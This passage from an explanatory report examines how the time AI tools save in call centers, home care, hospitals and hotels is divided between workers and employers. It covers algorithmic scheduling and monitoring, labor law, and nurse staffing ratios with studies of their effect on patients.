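Agents had to take over in 65% of the chats. When the customer was already unhappy, they replied more slowly and wrote less than in other takeovers, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was because they saw little chance of putting things right. The 50% longer duration includes the AI's part of the conversation, so agents did not necessarily work 50% longer. Some of these customers might have become angry even if a human agent had handled the whole chat, and matching similar chats cannot fully rule this out.

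In the trial, agents with the AI system also switched away to other customers less often during chats they handled entirely themselves, and they received slightly higher ratings on those chats. The hypothetical example leaves out this gain. The agents seem to have spent some of the freed time on customers with harder problems. Customers with standard problems got quicker answers but liked them less.

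Pay helps explain why agents could do this. Alibaba paid them per chat, including chats the AI finished alone, so they lost no pay by handing work to the software. The number of chats they handled at once did not change. Alibaba could later lower the rate per chat or assign agents more chats, which a 17-day trial would not show. The standard chats the AI handled also made up less than 6% of the total, so agents lost few of their easy contacts.

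Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a survey of 168 Korean call-center workers that a trade union federation's research institute carried out between September and November 2025. The average number of complaints workers dealt with per day rose 18%, from 8.55 before AI to 10.08 afterward. Most (60.8%) said their conditions had worsened, while 23.7% had expected them to improve. Only 1.5% reported any consultation between management and workers about introducing AI.

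The survey is small, comes from an organization with a position on the issue, and seems to rely on workers' memories of how things were before. But customers gave a similar account. In the institute's separate survey of 706 people who had used call-center AI, 54.2% were dissatisfied and 18% were satisfied. Callers who have failed to get help from a machine are likely to be less patient with the person who answers next.

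The article's headline quotes a worker who now spends an extra hour after shifts on post-call processing, work that AI is supposed to shorten. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this can happen. It draws on interviews with 13 agents at a Chinese electricity company, where software transcribed calls and filled in forms. The transcripts saved agents from memorizing addresses and meter numbers, but the forms often needed so much trimming and correction that one team leader thought typing them from scratch might have been faster.

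The Korean call-center results contrast with the extra rest that Suh and Oh found among Korean workers in general. This contrast is only weak evidence that rest depends on workers controlling their own workload, because the two surveys asked different questions about different kinds of AI.

### Firms that cut staff and changed their minds

Firms can misjudge how many staff they need after adopting AI. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. It withdrew the cuts weeks later. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer the phones, Information Age reports. The bank called its decision to cut the jobs an "error", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision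 to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

The cuts look too large even on the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week, which is about 44 calls for each of the 45 people. An agent working 35 hours a week at 83% occupancy would have to spend about 39 minutes on each call to fill the time, which is very long for the simple requests the bot was meant to take.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed course more slowly. In early 2024 it announced that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time agents and finishing conversations in two minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit that year, or about $57,000 for each full-time agent's worth of work. The company therefore planned to keep the gain, at least at first.

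Klarna's bot handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, according to CX Dive. If 700 people had each worked 160 hours that month to handle the same chats, they would have had about three minutes per chat, not 11. Klarna's figures are therefore consistent only if its agents had been handling almost four chats at once or the bot was taking the quickest ones. In the second case, much of the drop from 11 minutes to two reflects easier questions rather than faster service.

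Finextra reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded in 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again, but for a different kind of job. CX Dive describes a pilot in which agents work remotely and flexibly, an arrangement Siemiatkowski likened to Uber, with the aim of replacing thousands of outsourced workers. Customers may get better service, but the outsourced agents whose jobs the chatbot had not replaced would lose them to other people.

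Other firms have not reversed their cuts. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Salesforce, a US software company, had eliminated 4,000 support jobs by September 2025. Rehiring after AI cuts has become common enough to earn the nickname "AI boomerang", but Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* that nobody knows how often it happens. A list of well-known reversals is likely to miss the cuts that worked as the employer intended.

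### Jobs in the Philippines

Outsourcing employment grew in 2025 in the Philippines, which should be among the first places to lose jobs if AI were eliminating support work on a large scale. The sector, which includes IT and back-office work as well as call centers, employed 1.9 million people that year, up from 1.82 million a year earlier (Manila Bulletin, 2026). *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that contact centers and related services added about 60,000 jobs to reach 1.68 million. The contact center trade association credits AI with helping the industry, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026).

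Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees the Jevons paradox at work. The paradox is named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. By the same logic, cheaper customer service leads companies to buy more of it. Slok's claim that Philippine call centers employ 2 million people seems to refer to the whole outsourcing sector, but both have grown.

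Job growth in the Philippines does not show that AI creates support jobs overall. Call-center workers there earn roughly $243 to $1,948 a month, against an average of $2,866 in the United States, so some of the new jobs may have moved from higher-wage countries. AI could speed up that movement by making it easier for American firms to send work abroad. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the assistant improved the English of agents in the Philippines more than that of agents in the United States. The Straits Times also points out that Philippine employment might have grown faster without AI.

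The industry now expects much slower growth. In 2022 its main trade association, IBPAP, set a target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. IBPAP (2026) now projects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the lower figure would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) reports that the association attributed the cut to both AI and foreign competition. US proposals to keep call centers in the United States are another threat, unrelated to automation.

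IBPAP expects revenue of $43.3 billion in its low scenario and $50.5 billion in its high one. In both scenarios, revenue per worker would rise from about $21,000 in 2025 to between $23,400 and $23,600 in 2028, a gain of 11 or 12% before inflation. The projection does not show how that revenue would be divided between wages, profits and software costs. Outsourcing firms may not receive the full increase, because their clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours, according to Ammachchi (2026) in *The Philippine Paradox*.

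New workers may be affected first. An August 2026 Stanford study of US payroll records, reported by The Straits Times, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The researchers call these early indicators and do not claim that AI was the cause. The finding contrasts with evidence that AI helps novices most. A tool that gets a recruit up to speed in two months makes each recruit more valuable, but it can also reduce the number of recruits a firm needs.

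Employment totals can also include workers who have a job but no work. Philippine law lets an employer put staff on "floating status", suspending their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports that the US outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call-center workers. Former employees attributed it to the loss of a contract with the US telecommunications company Verizon, not to AI.

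## Algorithmic management: software that schedules, times and rates workers

Software sends call-center agents their next contact, plans nurses' shifts, records when home-care aides arrive and leave, and tells hotel housekeepers which room to clean next. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to schedule, assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. It affects who gains from AI because an employer can profit from idle time only by finding it and filling it with work. Software that logs every task can record most of the idle minutes on a ward, while a supervisor notices only some, and a scheduling program can use those records to plan the next month's shifts.

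### From forecast to reward

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how algorithms change the ways employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, three parts of control it takes from Richard Edwards. It identifies six mechanisms. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending the next step, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. Compared with older controls such as assembly lines and rule books, algorithmic systems collect more data, respond faster and are harder for workers to understand. The review describes what employers can do with such software but does not measure how often they do it.

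In care work, a forecast usually comes before any of the six. The table matches each step to the nearest mechanism. This is a simplification because one program may perform several steps.

| Step | What the software does | Mechanism | Effect on slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Predicts the number of clients from past records | None | Shows which hours have more staff than work |
| Schedule | Fits shifts to the forecast | Restricting | Removes those hours |
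| Assign | Picks the next client, room or call | Restricting, recommending | Closes pauses between clients |
| Monitor | Logs arrivals, departures and task times | Recording | Makes the remaining pauses visible |
| Rate | Turns the logs into a score | Rating | Makes pauses costly to the worker |
| Reward or discipline | Steers shifts, pay or warnings by score | Rewarding, replacing | Encourages workers to give up pauses themselves |

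The first two steps can remove slack without anyone ordering people to work faster. The unit in the time ledger needed seven workers for 84 clients a day, which left each worker 60 minutes of slack. With the AI tool, each client takes about 31.4 minutes, including checking, instead of 35, so the unit needs only 6.3 workers a day. A manager who plans each day by hand rounds up to seven, which leaves each worker about 103 minutes of slack. Software that plans the whole week returns average slack to 60 minutes by scheduling six people on five days and seven on the other two. The employer then uses 44 shifts a week instead of 49, a saving of about a tenth.

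In this example, the software applied an old target for how busy workers should be to new, shorter task times, which took back the saved time without any manager deciding to do so. Whoever sets that target therefore decides who gets most of the saved time, and workers may not know the target exists.

### How common the software is, and what it does to workers

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of algorithmic management tool. It calls the results the first representative figures comparing how many firms in different countries use such software.

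| | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures cover the whole economy, not care work specifically, and the definition is broad enough to include a simple program that records working hours. They show that most managers have some such software, but not that it sets the pace of work. Firms used it more often to reward good performance (23%) than to punish poor performance (14%).

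Some 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, crediting better information, speed and more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds of managers using the tools had at least one concern, and 27% thought the tools did not protect workers' physical and mental health well enough. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers, according to their managers, while almost none of the workers in the Korean call-center survey reported being consulted. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and managers and workers may also disagree about what counts as consultation.

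Good numbers on workers' health come mainly from research on monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with about 23,000 people. Monitored people reported slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11) and performed no better (−0.01). Monitoring accounted for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. If watching people does not make them work better, employers probably gain more from software that determines how many people work and which client comes next.

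Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*, surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large US retail and food-service companies. Workers whose schedules were unstable, with late changes or canceled shifts, for example, slept worse and were more distressed. These problems were more strongly associated with unstable schedules than with low pay. The survey did not establish whether software had built the schedules, so it links the problems to unpredictable shifts but not specifically to algorithmic scheduling.

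Software can also make shifts more predictable, which is one of employers' arguments for it. In a randomized trial at 28 Gap clothing stores, managers in some stores gave staff more consistent hours, and a phone app let workers swap shifts without asking a manager. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports that sales per hour of labor rose 5.1%, because sales rose 3.3% and hours fell 1.8%. Most of the financial gain went to the company, though workers did get steadier shifts. The same changes might cost a hospital more, because a ward has more emergencies than a store.

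### Home care: visits on the clock

US law requires electronic timing of most publicly funded home care visits. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, states must use electronic visit verification for personal care and home health visits paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, or lose some federal funding. The system records the type of service, client, worker, date, place, and start and end times. Aides usually check in with a phone app or by calling from the client's landline.

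Congress wanted electronic visit verification to stop agencies from billing for visits that never took place, so the payer is the intended winner. Clients can also gain, because the record lets them prove it if they are owed an hour of care and get 40 minutes. Alexandra Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), a study for the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews with workers and clients. Aides spent unpaid time correcting failed check-ins, sometimes waited for their pay until the record was right, and worried that an outing with a client would look like an absence. Interviews can't show how often this happens or how much fraud the system has prevented, and a fair assessment would need to count both.

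In the UK, many councils and home-care agencies use similar electronic call monitoring, and some pay only for logged minutes. Suppose a carer earns £14 per hour of contact and makes ten half-hour visits, with ten minutes of travel between each. She earns £70 for six and a half hours, or £10.77 an hour, which is below the 2026 adult minimum wage of £12.71. Travel between clients counts as work under minimum-wage law, so her employer owes her about £12.60 more.

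If an AI tool shortens a home care worker's notes by four minutes a visit, she leaves each client four minutes sooner. Because she is paid by the minute, over ten visits her logged time falls by 40 minutes and her pay by £9.33. If her employer tops up her wage as the law requires, she still loses about £8.50. In return she gets ten scattered pieces of free time, each too short to be much use. The agency keeps the saving unless the council also pays it by the minute, in which case the council keeps it. A salaried doctor using the same tool would finish work earlier for the same pay.

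Home-care clients want help getting up, eating lunch and going to bed, so a schedule that follows demand leaves long gaps in the middle of the day. If the employer does not pay for those gaps, a program that minimizes paid hours does not penalize them. In 2020, a London employment tribunal ruled in favor of ten home-care workers in the borough of Haringey, and treated travel and waiting time of up to 60 minutes between visits as working time. Other tribunals do not have to follow that decision, but if they did, scheduling software would have to count gaps of that length as a cost.

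### Hospitals: HCA's Timpani

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed a scheduling tool called Timpani with the data company Palantir and introduced it in 2023. It now runs at roughly 130 of HCA's 190 locations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Wired. HealthTrust's *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions* explains that machine learning predicts the number of patients and the staff they will need. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) describes how the program then tries millions of possible schedules, taking account of nurses' skills, preferences and scheduling rules.

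The clearest measured gain goes to managers. HealthTrust reports that the average time to plan a month's schedule fell from 15 hours to three. HCA Healthcare quotes a nursing director who now has more time to talk with staff and help patients. But nurses told Wired they spend more time trying to trade shifts or appeal schedules. On a unit with 40 nurses, the 12 hours the manager saves equal 18 minutes per nurse per month. If Timpani adds more than that to the time each nurse spends on messages and appeals, the unit as a whole has lost time.

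HCA and its nurses also disagree about whether the schedules are any good:

| Subject | HCA's account | Nurses' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Requested days off | Nurses get 98 to 99% of them | At one site, nearly every nurse had to work one within a year |
| Requested shifts | The tool considers preferences | One nurse asked for 50 specific shifts and got fewer than half |
| Experience | Over 98% of schedules include a mix of skills | One nurse worked recent shifts with only junior colleagues |
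| Final say | Nursing leaders decide | Local managers must refer problems to a central team |

Some of these claims are compatible. A nurse can get her days off and still work the wrong shifts on the other days, and a schedule with a good mix of experience overall can include one night without it. The figures for days off are harder to reconcile. If a nurse requests three days off in every four-week schedule and the software overrides 1% of requests at random, she has a 32% chance of losing at least one requested day in a year, or 55% if it overrides 2%. For nearly every nurse at one site to lose one, the software there must have overridden a much larger share of requests than average, or the nurses must have made far more requests.

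Referring problems to headquarters in Nashville matters more than the error rate. Nurses say some local managers could once edit the schedules themselves. A manager who knows that a nurse has a sick parent can take that into account, which a distant team probably can't. This is the separation of planning from doing that Braverman described, but here the ward manager loses discretion along with the nurses. The change could also make decisions fairer, since a distant team has no favorites.

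HCA denies that it designed Timpani to cut staffing at patients' expense. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, has written that Timpani reduced the use of expensive contract nurses and improved retention. A union leader at an HCA psychiatric center claims that several colleagues quit over the tool and that injuries rose in its first year. Neither side has published a comparison with similar hospitals that do not use Timpani. A former HCA data science manager alleges in a lawsuit that the company routinely deleted data needed to audit the tool. HCA had not formally responded in court as of early October.

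Wells and Park (2026) examine Timpani in *AI Comes for Nursing*, written for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. They held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and listed the AI tools a nurse encounters in a typical day. Focus groups are useful for identifying problems but don't show how common they are, and the participants were union members. Nurses said the software had made them work six shifts in a row, according to a Bloomberg story carried by El Financiero, *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). The nurses quoted by name in the Wired story are leaders of National Nurses United, which represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses.

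Wells and Park also dispute HCA's premise that the country is short of nurses. If there is a shortage, software that spreads nurses more evenly helps patients, but if there isn't, a hospital could fill the gaps by hiring, and the software mainly helps it avoid doing so. The answer may differ between cities, and each hospital's job vacancies and pay offers would be better evidence than either side's general claim.

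Better evidence for forecasting comes from a staffing model that researchers at Columbia Business School and Hackensack University Medical Center piloted in an emergency department with about 90,000 patients a year. The model set baseline staffing weeks ahead, then used more recent data to advise on whether to call in extra nurses. Hourly labor costs fell by more than $160, or about $1.4 million a year, while waiting and treatment times stayed stable, according to Columbia Business School's *AI-Driven Nurse Staffing Can Cut Costs and Maintain Patient Access*. The pilot compared the same department before and after, so other changes could have contributed to the savings.

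The saving is roughly $16 per patient, and it went to the hospital at first. Part of it came out of workers' pay, because the department relied less on travel nurses and expensive last-minute shifts. Permanent nurses may have gained steadier hours or lost chances to earn extra, and the reported results do not include their workload. Forecast errors may also delay patients, since each missing nurse per hour in the study was associated with a delay of about two minutes.

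Managers can use the same monitoring data to protect workers' spare time or to remove it. TechTarget's *How real-time data empowers ‘healthy’ nursing units at HCA* describes a separate HCA tool that shows charge nurses who has taken a break and who is falling behind. HCA's chief nursing executive says they use it to make sure nurses get their breaks and to help those who are struggling. A manager under pressure to cut costs could instead use it to find nurses with time to take another patient.

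### Kaiser's advice nurses

Nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines in California decide by phone whether a caller needs urgent care. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticize calls of more than 15 minutes or raise them at performance meetings (*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026). They said that call time counts toward a monthly score, that software predicts each day whether they are being unproductive, and that AI has rated their empathy and tone of voice.

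Kaiser told The Markup that it does not judge staff by average handle time or hold them to targets for call length. It said that people review the results of any tools it uses, but declined to describe the tools. The two accounts conflict unless Kaiser uses some other measure of time, such as a flag on long calls. Seeing the scorecards would settle the question. Both sides had a stake in the story because the California Nurses Association was about to negotiate a contract for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, 1,000 of them in call centers.

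Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until police arrived. She worried that the call would distort her average call time for weeks, but the effect was probably small. If a nurse takes 500 calls a month averaging 12 minutes, one 60-minute call raises the average by about six seconds. The nurses describe something closer to a rule that flags each long call, which would hurt her much more and penalize her for the calls in which clients most need time.

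Another nurse said she cut short a conversation with an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, because she feared a reprimand. If an AI tool saved a nurse like her time on notes, she might not dare spend it on the next caller. Sanchez said she had not seen anyone fired over call length, but the fear of being marked down may be enough to keep calls short.

### Hotel housekeepers

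Hotel apps control the order in which housekeepers clean rooms. Housekeepers at a Philadelphia Marriott used to receive a list of rooms in the morning and plan their own route. Juliana Feliciano Reyes reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2018 that an app had begun giving them rooms one at a time, sending them back and forth between floors. Hotels have a good reason to do this, because the app can prioritize rooms that arriving guests are waiting for.

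The new room order gets the guest into a room sooner, but the housekeeper has to push a heavy cart farther. If it adds three minutes of walking before each of 14 rooms, she loses 42 minutes of cleaning time. Unless the hotel lowers her quota, she has to clean each room three minutes faster. The hotel's records would still show 14 rooms cleaned and no loss of productivity.

Housekeeping was already dangerous before these apps. *Occupational Injury Disparities in the US Hotel Industry* (Buchanan et al., 2010) reports 7.9 injuries a year per 100 housekeepers at 50 hotels between 2003 and 2005, compared with 5.2 for all hotel workers. A faster pace would plausibly raise that rate, but the published evidence about the apps consists mainly of housekeepers' own accounts. Hotels could test whether the apps increase injuries by comparing injury logs from before and after they introduced one.

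### Nurses by the shift

A hospital that hires through a nurse-staffing platform has less unneeded staff time to cut, because it buys only the shifts it expects to need. The main platforms in the United States are Clipboard Health, ShiftKey, CareRev and IntelyCare, according to AI Now Institute's *Nurses sound alarm as Uber for Nursing apps push to deregulate healthcare* (2026). The ten most prominent platforms have raised about $1.4 billion, and ShiftKey is valued at $2 billion. Investors evidently expect the platforms to keep a good part of the productivity gain.

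On some apps, nurses bid against each other for shifts. Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 gig nurses and nursing assistants for *Uber for Nursing* (2024), a Roosevelt Institute study. The workers described underbidding one another, paying fees, and losing standing on the app when they canceled a shift. These apps can use all six of Kellogg and colleagues' mechanisms at once, since they control which shifts a nurse sees, record her attendance, rate her, and offer her more or less work. In Proof News' *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, Wells says the larger threat to care workers is worse jobs, not fewer jobs. The app companies did not respond to Proof News.

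Platforms help employers and clients find staff at short notice. A nursing home whose night nurse calls in sick at 6 p.m. may find a replacement in minutes. Some nurses also like choosing their own days, though interviews with 29 people cannot show how many are satisfied. A good test would compare platform nurses' yearly earnings, after accounting for fees and unpaid waiting time, with those of staff nurses.

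When AI saves workers' time, employers that fill shifts through an app can cut shifts faster than those with permanent staff. If AI charting lets a nursing home run a night shift with one nurse fewer, a home with permanent staff has to change rosters, wait for someone to leave, or lay someone off, while a home that fills the shift through an app can stop posting it the next day.

### What the law limits

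The European Union has the most specific law, the Platform Work Directive, which member states had until December 2, 2026 to write into national law (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Platforms must tell workers about their automated systems, let them contest decisions that affect their working conditions, and give them access to human review of significant ones. A human must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms may not use automated monitoring in ways that put undue pressure on the workers they employ, which is the closest the directive comes to limiting the pace of work.

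Most EU countries missed the deadline to adopt the laws the directive requires. On December 1, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Two days later, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) put the total at four, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania. Workers elsewhere generally cannot rely on the directive in court against a private platform until their own country acts, although the European Commission can take late governments to court.

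The directive covers platforms, which are spreading into health and care work, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. It would probably protect a nurse who finds shifts through an app, but not a nurse on a hospital's payroll whose schedule comes from similar software. The hospital nurse has to rely on more general rules. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted significant decisions made entirely by machine, but a hospital can often avoid that restriction by having a manager approve the schedule. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces. That ban would probably rule out the ratings of empathy and tone that Kaiser nurses describe.

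The United States has no comparable federal law, and the OECD describes a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. California's governor signed a law in 2026 that forbids firing or disciplining a worker on the basis of AI alone, Bot Mutiny reports. The law requires a person to review the decision and the employer to give written notice. Such laws protect workers from wrongful firing but do much less about ordinary decisions that reduce slack, such as scheduling 44 shifts instead of 49, because those decisions don't discipline anyone.

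Local scheduling laws can give workers a share of the gains from scheduling software. Chicago's Fair Workweek ordinance covers lower-paid workers at large employers in several industries, including health care and hotels. Employers must post schedules 14 days ahead. Software can still move an aide from a quiet Tuesday to a busy Wednesday after that, but the employer usually owes an extra hour's pay for the change.

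## Staffing ratios: what happens when the number of clients per worker is fixed

Scheduling laws such as Chicago's make late changes more expensive, but employers can still decide how many clients each worker serves. A staffing ratio, a legal or contractual limit on clients per worker, restricts that choice. California has limited hospital nurses' patient loads since 2004, and several other governments have followed. These laws have usually raised staffing. The evidence that patients do better is fairly strong in Queensland, Australia, and mixed in California.

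### Where a saved minute can go

In the time ledger, freed time can go to extra clients, longer contact, checking the tool's output, more slack or a shorter shift. A ratio removes the first option wherever it binds, meaning wherever workers already have as many clients as the law allows. Employers then have more reason to use an option that the ledger left out, which is to give workers tasks that other staff used to do. If those tasks take *x* minutes a shift, the ledger becomes:

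n·d = n·e + v + x + (s′ − s) + (H − H′)

In the earlier example, a tool freed 48 minutes across 12 clients, and checking took five. If 12 is the legal limit, the remaining 43 minutes could go to clients, about three and a half minutes each, or to the worker as slack. The employer could also lay off a clerk and have the worker answer the phone in that time.

The ratio also changes how much the employer can gain. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and 20 nurses on a 12-hour shift, and AI note-taking saves the nurses a combined 12 hours, roughly the best case in the US study of ambient nursing notes. Without a ratio, the hospital could run the shift with 19 nurses at about 5.3 patients each, saving $540 at $45 an hour. With a limit of five patients per nurse, it has to keep all 20, but it could cut one aide at $20 an hour and save $240. The most it would pay for the software falls from $27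 to $12 per nurse per shift. A ratio can therefore protect nurses' time but also make hospitals slower to buy the software.

Hospital ratios usually limit the number of patients a nurse has at one moment, not over a whole shift. If software speeds up discharge paperwork, beds refill sooner, and a nurse who never has more than five patients at once may care for seven in a day instead of six. That means more admissions, which are demanding work. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, a study of 138,133 patients on general wards, found that the risk of death was 5% higher on days when admissions per nurse exceeded 125% of the ward's average.

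A staffing ratio offers less protection when an employer already has more staff than it requires. A hospital that gives each nurse four patients where the law allows five could use AI to justify moving to five, which would cut the number of nurses for 100 patients from 25 to 20.

### Ratios, scores and hours

Governments set minimum staffing in several ways, and each leaves the employer a different route to freed time.

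| Rule | What it fixes | Example | Employer's easiest route to freed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Patients per nurse at any moment | California hospitals | Fewer aides and clerks, faster patient turnover |
| Acuity-based staffing | Nursing hours, from a score of each patient's needs | Ireland's pilot wards | Lower scores |
| Minimum hours | Nursing hours per resident per day | California nursing homes | Fewer cooks and cleaners, less-trained carers |

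Under acuity-based staffing, a hospital scores how much nursing care each patient needs, converts the scores into hours and schedules enough nurses to cover them. This gives the sickest patients more nursing time, which a fixed ratio does not do by itself. But it can also automatically give the employer the time that AI saves. Suppose 24 patients each need 4.5 nursing hours a day, or 108 hours. If AI cuts daily documentation by 15 minutes per patient and the hospital updates its formula, the ward needs only 102 hours, a reduction of half a 12-hour shift.

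The review *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* concludes that the question of how to calculate the right number of nursing hours "remains unanswered". A hospital that wants to look well staffed therefore has some freedom to choose a favorable formula. In eight public hospitals in Catalonia, patients needed an average of 4.5 nursing hours a day and nurses had 2.6 hours available, according to *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*. To reach the 90% coverage that the researchers consider safe without hiring anyone, the hospitals would have to lower the average estimate of need to 2.9 hours. That is a reduction of 1.6 hours per patient per day, more than a note-taking tool could actually save.

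Some places set no binding ratio. England has national guidelines but no direct legal or financial consequences for ignoring them, according to *A Delphi-based framework for optimizing nurse staffing in Chinese hospitals*. Twelve US states followed California with laws that required only staffing committees or public reporting, as *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* describes. Japan pays hospitals more for better-staffed wards. In 2006 it added a higher rate for wards with seven patients per nurse, when the best previous standard was about ten, according to *The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules*. Japanese hospitals then hired more nurses and shortened patients' stays. Under such a scheme, a hospital that uses AI to cut nurses loses the higher fee, so the fee discourages cuts much as a legal limit would.

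### Patients in California

California passed its nurse staffing law in 1999, and it took effect in January 2004. The law limited general medical and surgical wards to six patients per nurse at first and five from 2005, according to Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory Nurse Staffing Ratios and Hospital Quality* (2009).

*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken et al., 2010) compares nurses' workloads with patients' death rates, using a 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Nurses on California's medical and surgical wards had about two fewer patients each than those in the other two states, and hospitals with lighter workloads had fewer deaths. The researchers estimated that matching California's workloads would have meant 10.6% fewer surgical deaths in Pennsylvania and 13.9% fewer in New Jersey. But the study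 compares hospitals at a single point in time, and those that employ more nurses may also have better equipment or management, which would make nurses look more effective than they are.

Hospitals that already met the limit in 2000 did not need to change, while others had to hire nurses. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010) used this difference in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* to compare 294 California hospitals before and after the law. Their main outcome was failure to rescue, the death rate among patients with a serious complication such as sepsis or pneumonia. The table groups hospitals by how many patients each nurse had before the law.

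| Patients per nurse, 2000–02 | Hospitals | Average before | Average after (2005–06) | Failure to rescue before | Failure to rescue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The law cut the load of nurses in the worst-staffed hospitals from about seven patients each to fewer than five. The best-staffed hospitals did not reduce staffing toward the legal minimum, although some people expect a minimum to become a target. Deaths fell in every group of hospitals, but they fell least where staffing improved most. Cook and colleagues found no sign that the law itself saved lives.

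The study could easily have missed a real benefit. Before the law, each additional patient per nurse was associated with a failure-to-rescue rate about 0.3 percentage points higher. By that measure, the reduction of 2.35 patients per nurse at the worst-staffed hospitals would lower the rate by only about 0.7 points, while rates were falling by two to four points everywhere. Cook and colleagues' estimates were close to zero but imprecise. They suggest that extra nurses may help only in combination with other improvements.

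Barbara Mark and colleagues (2013), in *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation*, compared California hospitals with those in 12 states without such a law. Nurse staffing rose more in California. Failure to rescue (death after a treatable complication) fell more in some California hospitals, but infections from medical care rose more in some, and postoperative sepsis and respiratory failure did not change significantly. Hospitals with more nurses may also notice and record more infections. Cook and colleagues dropped pressure sores as an outcome for a similar reason: rates were rising at the best-staffed hospitals, probably because nurses there were recording them more carefully.

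### Patients in Queensland

In 2016 Queensland limited nurses on medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to an average of four patients by day and seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (McHugh et al., 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others, using nurse surveys and patient records from 2016 and 2018.

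The odds that a patient died within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, though the rise could be due to chance. Relative to the comparison hospitals, the odds fell by about 17%. Readmissions rose only in the comparison hospitals, and stays shortened more in the hospitals with ratios. McHugh and colleagues estimated that the extra staffing prevented 145 deaths and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the additional nurses cost.

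The government chose the 27 hospitals rather than assigning them at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. The study is still the best evidence that a ratio law can help patients. The financial gain went to Queensland's government, which runs and largely funds the state's public hospitals.

Studies of daily variation support the link between nurse staffing and survival, though they are not evidence for ratios specifically. The study of 138,133 patients compared each ward with its own average, which removes lasting differences between good and bad wards. Each day a patient spent with below-average registered nurse staffing raised the risk of death by about 3%. The Catalan study found a 59% lower risk of death for patients who received at least 90% of the nursing hours they needed, but staffing alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.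 Very sick patients need more nursing hours, so the same staffing covers a smaller share of their needs, and they are also more likely to die.

### Nurses, aides and support staff

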